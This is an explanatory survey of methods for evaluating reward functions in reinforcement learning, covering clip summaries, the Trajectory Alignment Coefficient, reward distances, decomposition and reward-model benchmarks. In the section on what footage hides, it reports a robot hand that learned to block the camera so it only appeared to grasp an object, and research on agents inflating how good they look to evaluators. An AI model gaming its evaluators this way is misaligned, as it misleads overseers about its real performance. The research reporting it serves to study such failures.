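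*I Don't Think So* (2021) makes a similar criticism of algorithms that summarise each agent separately. Two agents of very different ability can act alike in the states that both rate as most important, so their summaries may look alike. The paper proposes selecting states where the agents disagree. An evaluator choosing between two reward functions needs this kind of comparison, but researchers have studied it less. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states and two that compare policies. HIGHLIGHTS remains a common reference point, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as the baseline in a user study of written summaries.

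### Changing part of a trajectory

A clip of what the agent did doesn't show how much reward it would have received for doing something else. Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, add that comparison by taking part of a trajectory, generating an alternative that starts in the same state, and showing both with their average reward per state. In their illustration, a car averages 4 when it drives straight and 2 when it swerves, so a viewer might guess that the function penalises swerving or getting close to the next lane.

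Comparing the total rewards for alternative trajectories can distinguish reward functions that lead to identical behaviour. When waiting delays the car by one second, cars trained on A and B both wait, so ordinary clips would not show the difference between the two functions. But a trajectory in which the car cuts in has a total reward of −2 under A and −6 under B. Nobody has to train an agent to cut in, because a computer can calculate the reward for any trajectory it can generate.

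Most alternatives would be useless to a viewer, so the method scores each pair on six criteria. A good alternative has a clearly different reward, resembles the original, and adds something to the pairs already shown. It starts in a state where the policy strongly favours some actions, is plausible behaviour for an agent trained on the function, and is short. One search algorithm builds the alternative step by step, simulating many possible continuations. A simpler algorithm makes the agent deviate from the original three times and then lets it follow its policy.

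Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network as a stand-in for a human. In their small grid world, an agent rescues people from a burning building, and another algorithm had learned the reward function from demonstrations. The network received 46 measurements of each trajectory, such as the average distance from an object, and learned from 800 pairs to predict the rewards. Its predictions on new pairs had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards. It learned most from alternatives produced by the step-by-step search and much less from randomly generated ones.

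The test shows that the pairs contain usable information about the reward function. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether people could extract it. No evaluator would study 800 pairs, and people might need different pairs than the network did. The network improved most when the search favoured large differences in reward, and hardly at all when it favoured short trajectories. Short trajectories probably matter more to people, who can follow only a few changes at once.

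### What footage hides

Even an ideal selection of clips contains only what happened in the available trajectories. Rarer events take more footage to see. If a policy crashes on one trip in a hundred, an evaluator has to watch 299 random trips for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. An algorithm can search thousands of simulated trips for crashes, but the viewer then can't tell how often they happen. In the Pac-Man experiments, some people rejected an agent because a clip showed a ghost catching it. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely the selected situations are.

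Some quantities aren't visible in a clip. Two driving agents can follow the same path but use different amounts of fuel, and raters of the care robot described earlier couldn't see that its arm was pressing hard enough to hurt. A number beside the video can solve this if somebody knows which number to display.

The position of the camera can also mislead people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes agents trained without a written reward function. People compared pairs of short clips, an algorithm fitted a reward function to their choices, and the agent trained on the result. OpenAI's post about this research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), includes an early case of the camera misleading people. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object,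 so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of failure mathematically. In its model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the trajectory with the higher expected return under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted reward function measures how good a trajectory looks to the evaluator.

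Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful grasp by the robot hand is worth 1, that a real attempt succeeds 70% of the time, and that evaluators can see whether it did. Real attempts then have an average return of 0.7, and evaluators also value them at 0.7. A hand that only blocks the view has a return of 0, but if evaluators think there is an 80% chance that it is holding the object, they value it at 0.8. Training on their choices therefore favours blocking the view, though it would favour real attempts if they put the chance below 70%.

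Lang and colleagues prove that such a policy must go wrong in at least one of two ways. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. For any policy,

apparent return − true return = average overestimation − average underestimation.

When one policy looks best, another has the highest true return, and neither is best on both counts, the first has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the second. Apparent return minus true return is therefore larger for the first policy, so evaluators must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the second. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation deceptive inflation. This happens in the blocked-view example, where overestimation rises from 0 to 0.8.

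In the other case, overjustification, the agent sacrifices real performance to look as good as it is. One example in the paper is a software assistant that installs a package. A successful installation normally leaves no message in the log, so a suspicious user may assume that the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant therefore learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want to read.

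Taking the evaluator's limited view into account can help. In four simulated cases, Lang and colleagues told the learning algorithm exactly what a simulated evaluator would believe after each observation. In three of them, the agent learned the best policy, which it had failed to do without this information. Such precise knowledge of real people's beliefs is unlikely. In the fourth case, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons by the evaluator could reveal how much the user minded the suppression.

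The same limit applies to someone judging a finished reward function. If two functions differ only in how they reward things nobody can see, clips of the same trajectories can't show which one matches the expert's wishes. This evaluator has one advantage, because the agent trained on the reward function and not on the evaluator's approval, so training didn't push it to exploit the camera angle. That protection weakens when people repeatedly choose the best-looking agent and a language model builds the next reward functions on their choice. Footage can also mislead without that pressure, as footage from a distant camera did in the care-robot experiments.

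### The cost of watching

Comparing two clips is quick, but the time adds up over many pairs. According to OpenAI, a person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons in just under an hour, or roughly four seconds each. The person saw very little of the agent's roughly 70 hours of simulated experience. Comparing every pair is rarely possible, since 100 clips already form 4,950 pairs.

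Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to save time by letting people compare groups of clips. Their program arranges the clips in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The user selects two groups, watches the videos, moves any that don't belong, and chooses the better group. The program turns this choice into several preferences between individual clips, so comparing a group of five with a group of three, for example, produces five preferences. It also draws grey lines on the chart to suggest comparisons where the current reward model's predictions are uncertain.

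Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning trained a one-legged robot to hop to the right, using both this program and ordinary pairs for 21 minutes each. They were told to prefer movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker, so the researchers could check their answers.

| Result | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that contradicted the instructions' reward function | 12.8% | 10.8% |
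| Average return of the trained agents | 648 | 1,043 |

The group method also produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time, but one choice between groups counts as several preferences, so the gain in human judgement was smaller than that. The agents' higher return is more relevant. The group method produced the better agent for seven of the ten people, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance with so few participants.

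The paper's main result, a 69% improvement in the agents' returns, comes from simulated evaluators on six tasks. The simulated user of the interactive program chose groups by their true average returns, which a real person would have to estimate by watching. When the researchers gave every method the same number of preferences, the interactive method's lead over pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.078). Groups chosen only by the program did worse than pairs, so the benefit depended both on grouping the behaviours and on how the user explored them.

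Participants found the group method more efficient and useful but harder to use. One participant's group session produced the best-performing agent of all, and their pair session produced the second-best among the pair sessions, but they still described pairs as quicker to judge and less demanding. The chart was abstract because users couldn't see what a group contained until they selected it. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours at a time to trained users who can concentrate.

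People only need to compare a set of trajectories once. A computer can then calculate the returns of those trajectories under any new reward function and check them against the recorded choices. A function that matches those choices may still fail in situations that the set leaves out.

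## Summarising agreement with human preferences in one number

Once someone has compared a set of trajectories, a computer can check any reward function against those comparisons without training an agent. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) summarises their agreement as a number between −1 and 1. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* proposed it to measure how common and how severe misalignment is among human-designed reward functions.

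### Calculating the score

1. The domain expert compares trajectories and says which one in each pair is better, or that they are equally good. The expert can rank the whole set or compare only some of the pairs.
2. A computer calculates each trajectory's return under the reward function and its discount factor. If the expert compared behaviours with uncertain outcomes, such as a risky driving style, it calculates their expected returns.
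3. The computer counts the pairs that the expert and the returns put in the same order (P, the concordant pairs) and in opposite orders (Q, the discordant pairs). It also counts the pairs that are tied only in the returns (X₀) and only in the expert's judgement (Y₀).
4. It combines the counts using Kendall's tau-b, which Maurice Kendall published in 1945 as a way to handle ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀) × (P + Q + Y₀))

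The four behaviours in the driving example form six pairs. The person and the reward function agree on five and disagree on whether parking is better than the risky driving, which crashes one time in ten and has an expected return of 4. With no ties, TAC is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6), or about 0.67.

Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q) divided by the number of pairs. The share of pairs that the reward function gets right is then (1 + TAC) / 2, so a score of 0.67 means it gets 83% of pairs right, and a score of 0 means it gets half right, as random returns would on average. A function with a TAC of 0.5 still gets a quarter of the comparisons wrong.

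A tie lowers the score less than a reversal does. If the reward for a crash is −90 instead of −50, the risky driving has an expected return of exactly 0, the same as parking. The person and the function then agree on five pairs, and the sixth is tied only in the returns, which gives a score of 5 / √(5 × 6), or 0.91.

A tie in the expert's judgement can keep a sensible reward function from reaching a score of 1. In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, two of the 12 trajectories had 56 hunger-free steps each. A function that ranks one of them slightly higher and agrees with the expert on the other 65 pairs scores 65 / √(65 × 66), or 0.992.

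### What the score leaves out

Small changes to the driving rewards show how much information the single number loses.

| Reward function | Safe trip | Parked | Risky driving | Crash | Disagreement with the person | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 4 | −50 | Risky driving above parking | 0.67 |
| Parking returns 11 | 10 | 11 | 4 | −50 | Parking above a safe trip | 0.67 |
| Crash costs 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −90 | Risky driving tied with parking | 0.91 |
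| Crash costs 100 | 10 | 0 | −1 | −100 | None | 1 |

The original function and the one that gives 11 for parking have the same score but different faults. If parking returns 11, it returns more than any trip, so a fully trained agent will never drive. Under the original function, a safe trip is still the best outcome, but the agent will set off even when the car can't drive safely, for instance on an icy road where one trip in ten ends in a crash. TAC gives every pair equal weight, so an evaluator can't tell from the score which of these faults a function has.

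The score also doesn't depend on the size of an error. In this example, any crash penalty between 0 and 90 gives a TAC of 0.67, and any penalty above 90 gives a TAC of 1. Raising the penalty from 5 to 80 therefore doesn't change the score, although it lowers the crash rate at which driving becomes no better than parking from 67% to 11%.

A reward function can get a perfect score and still have a serious fault. With a crash penalty of 100, a car that crashes on one trip in twenty has an expected return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it still ranks above a parked car. The set of four behaviours doesn't include such a car, so the score can't reveal the problem.

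Published reward functions have had this kind of fault. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares a parked car with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions for which the researchers could calculate both returns, seven ranked the crash above staying parked. The other two correctly ranked a successful trip first, parking second and the crash last, which would give them a TAC of 1 on those three trajectories.

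Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function scored driving below staying parked. Even the strictest function gives driving the higher score when the car crashes about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but the other eight also allow far more crashes than would be acceptable.

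The choice of trajectories also affects the score. Suppose the expert adds six crashes of increasing severity to the four behaviours, and the original reward function ranks them all in the right order at the bottom. There are now 45 pairs and only the same one is reversed, so TAC rises from 0.67 to 0.96 even though the reward function hasn't changed. Comparing two functions' scores on the same set of trajectories is reasonable, but a score of 0.96 on one set isn't necessarily better than 0.67 on another.

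The expert's judgements limit the score too. Muslimani and colleagues assume these judgements are consistent. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward function can match at most two of the three comparisons, so its score cannot exceed 0.33. Disagreement between people has a similar effect. The people who compared racing agents for Ma and colleagues agreed on about 79% of pairs. A reward function that matched one of them perfectly would therefore score only about 0.57 on average against another.

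### Rescaling and shaping

Two reward functions can look different but rank every behaviour identically, and a useful score should treat them as equal. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes neither the ranking nor the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). Adding a constant to the reward at every step also preserves both if all trajectories have the same length or the task never ends. Otherwise, a positive constant favours longer trajectories and a negative one favours shorter ones, which can change the ranking.

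Designers also add rewards to help an agent learn faster, which is called reward shaping. Potential-based shaping does this without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For a driving agent, the potential might rise as the agent nears its destination, so that it gets some reward for progress before it arrives.

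Along a trajectory, nearly all these additions cancel, because the potential of each state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. After T steps, the return has changed by

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the task continues forever and γ is below 1, the term for the last state shrinks to zero. Only the potential of the first state remains, and it shifts the returns of all trajectories from that state by the same amount. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in this setting, TAC is guaranteed to stay the same under every potential-based shaping if and only if the two sides of each comparison share a distribution of start states.

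Without this condition, shaping can reverse the ranking of two trips even though the agent's best route from each starting place stays the same. Suppose a trip from the suburbs returns 5 and a trip from the city centre returns 4. If the potential is 2 in the suburbs and 0 in the centre, shaping changes the returns to 3 and 4, so the trip from the centre now ranks higher.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, found this problem with a different measure, which correlates the returns of two reward functions over many episodes. In a simple task where an object moves along a line from random starting points, the measure gave two equivalent functions a distance of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, when it should have been 0.

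Real trajectories end, so shaping can also change TAC through their final states. For example, the driving function with a crash penalty of 100 has a TAC of 1. Suppose the destination is 5 km away, the potential is minus the remaining distance, and there is no discounting. Shaping then adds 5 to the return of a successful trip, 2.5 if the car crashes halfway, and nothing if it stays parked. The expected return of risky driving becomes 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 97.5 = 3.75, which is higher than the return of parking, and TAC falls to 0.67, even though all the trajectories start in the same place. Using the same potential for all final states would prevent this.

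In the Hungry-Thirsty task, Muslimani and colleagues used a fixed starting cell for the trajectories they ranked, because of the condition on start states. The theorem holds only approximately in this task, because after 200 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the potential of the last state is still weighted at about 13% of its value.

Designers often shape rewards without any such guarantee. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of 19 publications on autonomous driving. They examined eight of these closely, and none discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy. In such cases, a change in TAC after shaping is informative because the shaping may have changed what the function rewards.

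### How many trajectories to rank

An expert can't rank every possible trajectory, so TAC is always calculated from a sample. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show clearly different behaviour. For the Hungry-Thirsty task, they took trajectories from partly trained agents and sorted them by the number of hunger-free steps into low (1 to 29), medium (30 to 59) and high (60 or more) groups. They drew four from each group for their user study, 12 in total.

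To test whether 12 trajectories are enough, they calculated TAC for 54 reward functions, including 31 from Booth and colleagues' participants, using samples of different sizes and a large set of 1,200 trajectories. They then compared the ranking of the 54 functions from each sample with the ranking from the large set. The table shows the average Kendall correlation between the two rankings over 50 samples of each size.

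| Trajectories | Pairs they form | Average correlation with the large set | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

If ties are ignored, a correlation of 0.828 means that a sample of 12 trajectories puts about 91% of pairs of reward functions in the same order as the large set. A sample of 25 does so for about 96% of pairs. The standard deviation also falls by two thirds, so an unlucky sample is much less likely. The larger sample seems worth the extra effort when a choice between two similar functions matters, because errors are probably most common when the scores are close.

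The test measures how well a small sample stands in for a larger one of the same kind, not whether the score is right. The ranking came from the task's success measure, so it had none of a human expert's mistakes or inconsistencies. All the trajectories came from one easy layout, with food and water in neighbouring corners, and more trajectories from it won't necessarily expose reward functions that fail when food and water are far apart.

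Ma and colleagues tested whether TAC predicts which reward function will produce the better agent, which is closer to what a practitioner needs to know. They used 400 preferences from a vision-language model that had compared pairs of trained racing agents. They calculated TAC from random subsets of these preferences, using the average reward per step instead of the return, and predicted that the model would prefer the agent whose reward function had the higher TAC.

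The predictions were clearly better than guessing only with about 100 preferences or more. The researchers' system had used TAC to discard weak reward functions before training, but it collected ten preferences per round over at most four rounds, so they concluded that this filter had probably not helped much.

Ranking 12 trajectories produces 66 pairs, so the gap in data between the two studies is smaller than the gap between 12 and 100. The racing game is a harder case because the preferences came from a model that sometimes disagreed with people, and the agents were only partly trained. TAC also doesn't measure how easily an algorithm can learn from a reward function. The number of comparisons that is enough in a small grid world is therefore a poor guide to the number needed elsewhere.

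### Distances from a reference reward function

TAC can also compare two reward functions if the returns under one replace the expert's ranking. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) used it this way in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* to check reward functions that algorithms had learned for simulated bodies. The reward function their method learned agreed best with the simulator's own on two of three tasks, scoring 0.72 for walking and 0.63 for standing. On the third task, running, it scored 0.60, while another method's function scored 0.88.

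Other measures were designed for this purpose. They require a reference reward function known to be right, and they compare its rewards for single transitions (a state, an action and the next state) with those of the function being tested. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward makes a large numerical difference without changing which behaviour is best.

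Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which deals with shaping before it compares anything. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states, A is a random action, and E stands for the average over them. If shaping makes it more rewarding to enter a state, it makes it less rewarding to leave that state, and the added terms cancel the two effects. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for opposite ones.

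EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that watching a trained agent would miss. In one grid world, two reward functions led to the same best path as long as every move worked as intended, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. On a slippery grid, where a move could go wrong, one of them made the agent keep further from a cliff than the other did.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, which is the return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. The limit is proportional to the distance and to a factor K, which grows when the chosen transitions poorly cover what the agents will do. In a world with 64 states and six actions, like Hungry-Thirsty, K could be as high as 24,576 even with evenly spread transitions. The guarantee can therefore be too loose to help with a decision, although regret does approach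 0 as the distance approaches 0.

Researchers built a reward function called Mirage to show how poor coverage of states can mislead. It matches the true function except near one remote state, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. Mirage's distance from the true function was 0.00005 when measured on the transitions of an expert agent, which never goes near that state, 0.017 on random movement, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage averaged a return of about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true function. An expert who ranks only sensible trajectories could also give Mirage a high TAC, because those trajectories would not go near the remote state.

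EPIC's random states cause another problem, because the adjustment uses rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as a car jumping from a motorway into a garage. A hand-written formula may give reasonable values for these, but a reward function learned from data may give arbitrary ones, since its training data contained nothing like them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It averages over the states that can follow from an action, which requires knowing how the environment behaves.

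Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances between reward functions that also use the environment's behaviour. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, first removes the effects of shaping and of moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. It then rescales the functions to the same size and measures the distance between them. The researchers prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, so worst-case regret is low when the distance is small and high when it is large. They show that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret, which covers all pairs of policies, not only the best ones. In their experiments, STARC distances also tracked worst-case regret more closely than EPIC and DARD.

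STARC and TAC can give different results for functions that reward luck. Suppose a traffic light is green half the time. One reward function gives 2 for reaching it on green and 0 on red, and another gives 1 either way. For any driving policy, the two functions give the same average reward, so their STARC distance is 0. But if an expert compares a trip that met a green light with one that met a red light, the first function ranks the green-light trip higher and the second ranks the two trips equally, so their TAC scores can differ. Comparing policies by their average results, which TAC also allows, avoids this.

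Most evaluators cannot use these measures because they require a reference function, and someone who already had the right function would use it instead. The measures are still useful for checking that a revised function is equivalent to a trusted older one. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers could also fit a careful reference function to a large set of human data once, then compare cheaper methods with it.

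However, a good reference isn't always the only good answer. Ma and colleagues measured how closely their machine-written racing rewards correlated with an expert-designed function, and found that this had almost no relationship with how well the agents placed in races (a correlation of −0.18). In that experiment, a large distance from the reference was no reason to reject a function, although a small distance is still reassuring.

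### Tests with a pass mark

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether to reject a reward function or an agent. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for tests that would establish, with as few questions as possible, whether an agent's values match a person's. They tried them in grid worlds and a driving simulation. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions is enough to check alignment across an infinite set of environments.

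Comparing a parked car with a crash is a simpler test of a reward function. It needs only one pair of trajectories and lets a designer find an important fault within minutes. A TAC score calculated from hundreds of ordinary pairs could stay close to 1 despite that fault. For faults that nobody would ever accept, a short list of comparisons that every function must pass is safer than an average.

A pass-or-fail test is less helpful for improving a reward function, because someone who changes a weight and fails again can't tell whether the change helped. Muslimani and colleagues therefore chose TAC for their study of practitioners tuning weights. With a smoothed version, Soft-TAC, an algorithm can tune the weights instead.

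Muslimani and colleagues also object that Brown's tests define alignment by the best policy alone. Two reward functions can share a best policy but rank the other policies differently. This matters when an agent learns during deployment, because most of its behaviour while learning is far from the best.

### Accuracy scores for language-model rewards

Developers of language models rely on accuracy, a score much like TAC. They train a reward model, usually itself a language model, to judge which answers people would prefer. Benchmarks then test it on pairs of answers to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Without ties, an accuracy of 83% corresponds to a TAC of 0.67. Accuracy leaves out the same things as TAC, including the size of each error.

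Whether accuracy is useful depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that scores on its benchmark predict results in best-of-N sampling well. In RLHF, high accuracy was necessary for good results but not sufficient, because results also depended on the training setup. The paper advises developers to use the top-ranked reward model's recipe to train one that fits their own setup, rather than use the top-ranked model as it is.

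One reason for the difference is that RLHF changes the answers that the reward model has to score. During training, the reward model scores only answers from the current version of the language model to prompts from the training set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead if these prompts and answers differ substantially from the benchmark's. TAC has the same weakness when an agent in training reaches situations that the ranked trajectories don't cover.

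*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that did about equally well on three benchmarks. Qwen3-14B picked the better answer in 74%, 88% and 65% of pairs. The researchers then used each reward model to train the same smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, under the same conditions. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science and mathematics, coding and following instructions, but the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

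Training with two reward models can have very different results even when their scores are nearly equal. A single pair of reward models can't show how often this happens, and it doesn't contradict the finding that very inaccurate reward models train language models poorly. The rewards rose steadily in both training runs, so a developer watching only the rewards would have missed the collapse. The researchers detected it by testing the language model's answers separately during training.

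## Showing which part of a reward function is wrong

To find the faulty weight behind a low alignment score, an evaluator needs a more detailed display, such as a list of the weights, the reward earned from each feature, or a sentence naming the feature in doubt.

### Two errors that cancel out

Suppose a passenger dislikes long trips and hard braking, and finds ten minutes on the road as bad as five hard brakes. Weights of −2 per minute and −4 per hard brake match this preference. A practitioner gets both weights wrong and proposes −3 and −2.

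| Trip | Minutes | Hard brakes | Return under the passenger's weights | Return under the proposed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 5 | −20 − 20 = −40 | −30 − 10 = −40 |
| Rushed | 8 | 9 | −16 − 36 = −52 | −24 − 18 = −42 |
| Gentle | 14 | 1 | −28 − 4 = −32 | −42 − 2 = −44 |

Both functions give the ordinary trip −40, because the proposed one takes off 10 points too many for time and 10 too few for braking. The total looks right, but a passenger who sees the two penalties separately can tell that the time penalty is three times the braking penalty, when they should be equal for this trip.

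The errors don't cancel out on the other trips. The passenger likes the gentle trip best and the rushed trip least, but the proposed function ranks the gentle trip last. It gets only one of the three pairs right, for a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) of −0.33. The practitioner can clearly tell from this score that something is wrong, but not that the braking penalty is too small relative to the time penalty. Changing the braking weight from −2 to −6 would fix the ranking, since −3 and −6 have the same ratio as −2 and −4.

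Splitting a return by feature, called reward decomposition, is most useful for comparing two trajectories, because a component that is the same for every trajectory can dominate the total without affecting the ranking. Every trip in the table takes at least eight minutes, so the proposed weights subtract at least 24 points from each. Compared with the rushed trip, the gentle one loses 18 points for six extra minutes and gains 16 for eight fewer hard brakes, so it scores 2 points lower. A passenger can judge whether avoiding eight hard brakes is worth six extra minutes without knowing what a reward function is.

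The weights alone are harder to judge. A penalty of 3 per minute and a penalty of 2 per hard brake look similar, but to compare their effects an evaluator has to know how many minutes and hard brakes a typical trip contains. This gets difficult with eight features on different scales, as in Lunar Lander.

No breakdown can show a feature the designer forgot, such as the distance to cyclists, because the components still add up to the total without it.

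### How much detail to show

Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of formats in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Some gave people direct information about the rewards, while others gave abstractions, which group related features. For example, an abstraction of a driving reward function could combine separate penalties for hard braking, sharp turns and sudden acceleration into a single entry for discomfort.

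Reward functions with more features led to higher workload and poorer understanding. Direct information worked well whether there were few features or many, but showing all or nearly all of the reward function was associated with higher workload. Participants understood reward functions better with abstractions than with any other format except direct information. When the reward function was complex, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

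Showing all the weights therefore seems sensible when there are few, and grouping them seems sensible when there are many. But a group can hide errors just as a total can. If the penalty for hard braking is too high and the penalty for sharp turns is too low, the group's entry for discomfort may still look right. An evaluator looking for a fault needs to be able to open a group and see its parts.

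The right grouping also depends on the setting. *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman's (2023) doctoral thesis, reports experiments that varied the number of features, the number of tasks people had to do at once, and the number of agents. Together they suggest a trade-off between giving people complete information and keeping their workload low. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the domain, the context and the user.

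### Testing what people understood

The thesis also proposes ways to measure how closely a person's idea of a reward function matches the real one. An analysis of people's results found two components: knowing which features matter and how much, and knowing what behaviour the function rewards. Later experiments used one test of each.

In the feature-ranking test, people rank features by importance. Their score is the number of pairwise comparisons their ranking shares with the true one, divided by the number of distinct comparisons in the two rankings combined. Suppose the true ranking is crashes, delay, fuel, and someone answers crashes, fuel, delay. They get two of the three comparisons right, but the two rankings contain four distinct comparisons, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

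In the best-demonstration test, people show what they think the best behaviour is. The score is

1 − (best return − person's return) / (best return − worst return).

This score depends heavily on how bad the worst behaviour is. In the first driving example, a safe trip returns 10 and a crash returns −50. Someone who thinks the car should stay parked gets a return of 0 and a score of 1 − 10/60 = 0.83, even though they have misunderstood the task.

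Both tests measure whether people understood the reward function they saw. Neither asks whether it is the right one.

### Detail that helps and detail that doesn't

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, had a computer make the groups. In one of their tasks, each cell of a 5 by 5 grid had a reward between −1 and 1, and people had to find the most rewarding path from a start to a goal. The computer divided the grid into between one and eight regions, which people saw as a heat map. To choose the regions, it maximised

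I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z),

where X is the cell, Y is its reward and Z is the region that contains it. The first term measures how much the region reveals about the reward, in bits. The second measures how much it reveals about the cell, which the researchers call complexity. The number β sets the price of detail. If it is high enough, the whole grid becomes one region.

People might understand a map better because it has more detail or because the detail is relevant. To separate these explanations, the researchers also made maps that grouped cells by column or row instead of by reward. A map of vertical strips can be as complex as one based on reward, but it is less useful for predicting a cell's reward. They measured the loss in accuracy with distortion, the average squared error of the best prediction of a cell's reward from its region.

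In a second task, the reward depended on the colour of samples that people collected along a path. Each task had one reward function that varied smoothly and one that didn't. After exclusions, 45 people remained in each task, and each person saw one map per reward function. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
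|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, falling with distance from the best cell | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

People understood the rewards better when the map predicted them more accurately. The correlation of −0.97 is so strong that the ranking test was probably close to reading values off the map. The correlations were weaker for planning a path, which takes more thought.

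The link between complexity and workload is less certain. It was significant for only one of the four reward functions when analysed separately, but for both tasks when Sanneman and colleagues pooled each task's two functions. In their model for the grid, workload rose from about 80 to 147 on their scale as detail increased from a single region to two bits, which is equivalent to four equally large regions.

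The strips are the most useful part of this experiment for someone designing a display, because they made the map more complex without making the rewards much clearer. A breakdown of a reward function can have the same problem if it separates features that hardly affect the ranking and combines the features that affect it more.

In the colour task, people with more accurate maps ranked the features better but did not plan significantly better paths. Sanneman and colleagues point to the task's more complicated displays and warn that the information needs to be presented carefully. An evaluator could likewise read every bar correctly and still not work out how an agent would act to maximise the total reward.

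### Pictures, numbers and both

Reward decomposition can also explain an agent's decisions. For each available action, the agent predicts the future reward of each type rather than one total, and the display shows these predictions as bars. If the action is cutting in front of another car, one bar might show the predicted loss of reward from delay and another the predicted loss from hard braking.

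In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested such bars on 124 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning. The participants had to work out how an agent made its decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw the bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the game that the agent's decision depends on most. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

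The experiment had about 31 people per group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from bars or saliency maps alone. A designer deciding whether to add a saliency map to the bars would want to know whether the combination beats bars alone, and a significant difference between the combination and the control group isn't evidence that it does.

Two later user studies combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, the method that selects clips of high-stakes decisions. Both the bars and the clips helped. The bars were generally more useful for identifying an agent's priorities, but the clips improved understanding further when agents' priorities differed only slightly. This fits the driving example, where penalties for time and braking are easy to read from the numbers but hard to estimate from footage.

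These experiments come closest to comparing a picture alone, numbers alone and both together. However, their participants judged agents instead of choosing between candidate reward functions. Their pictures also showed an agent's attention or behaviour, whereas a ranking plot shows disagreements with an expert.

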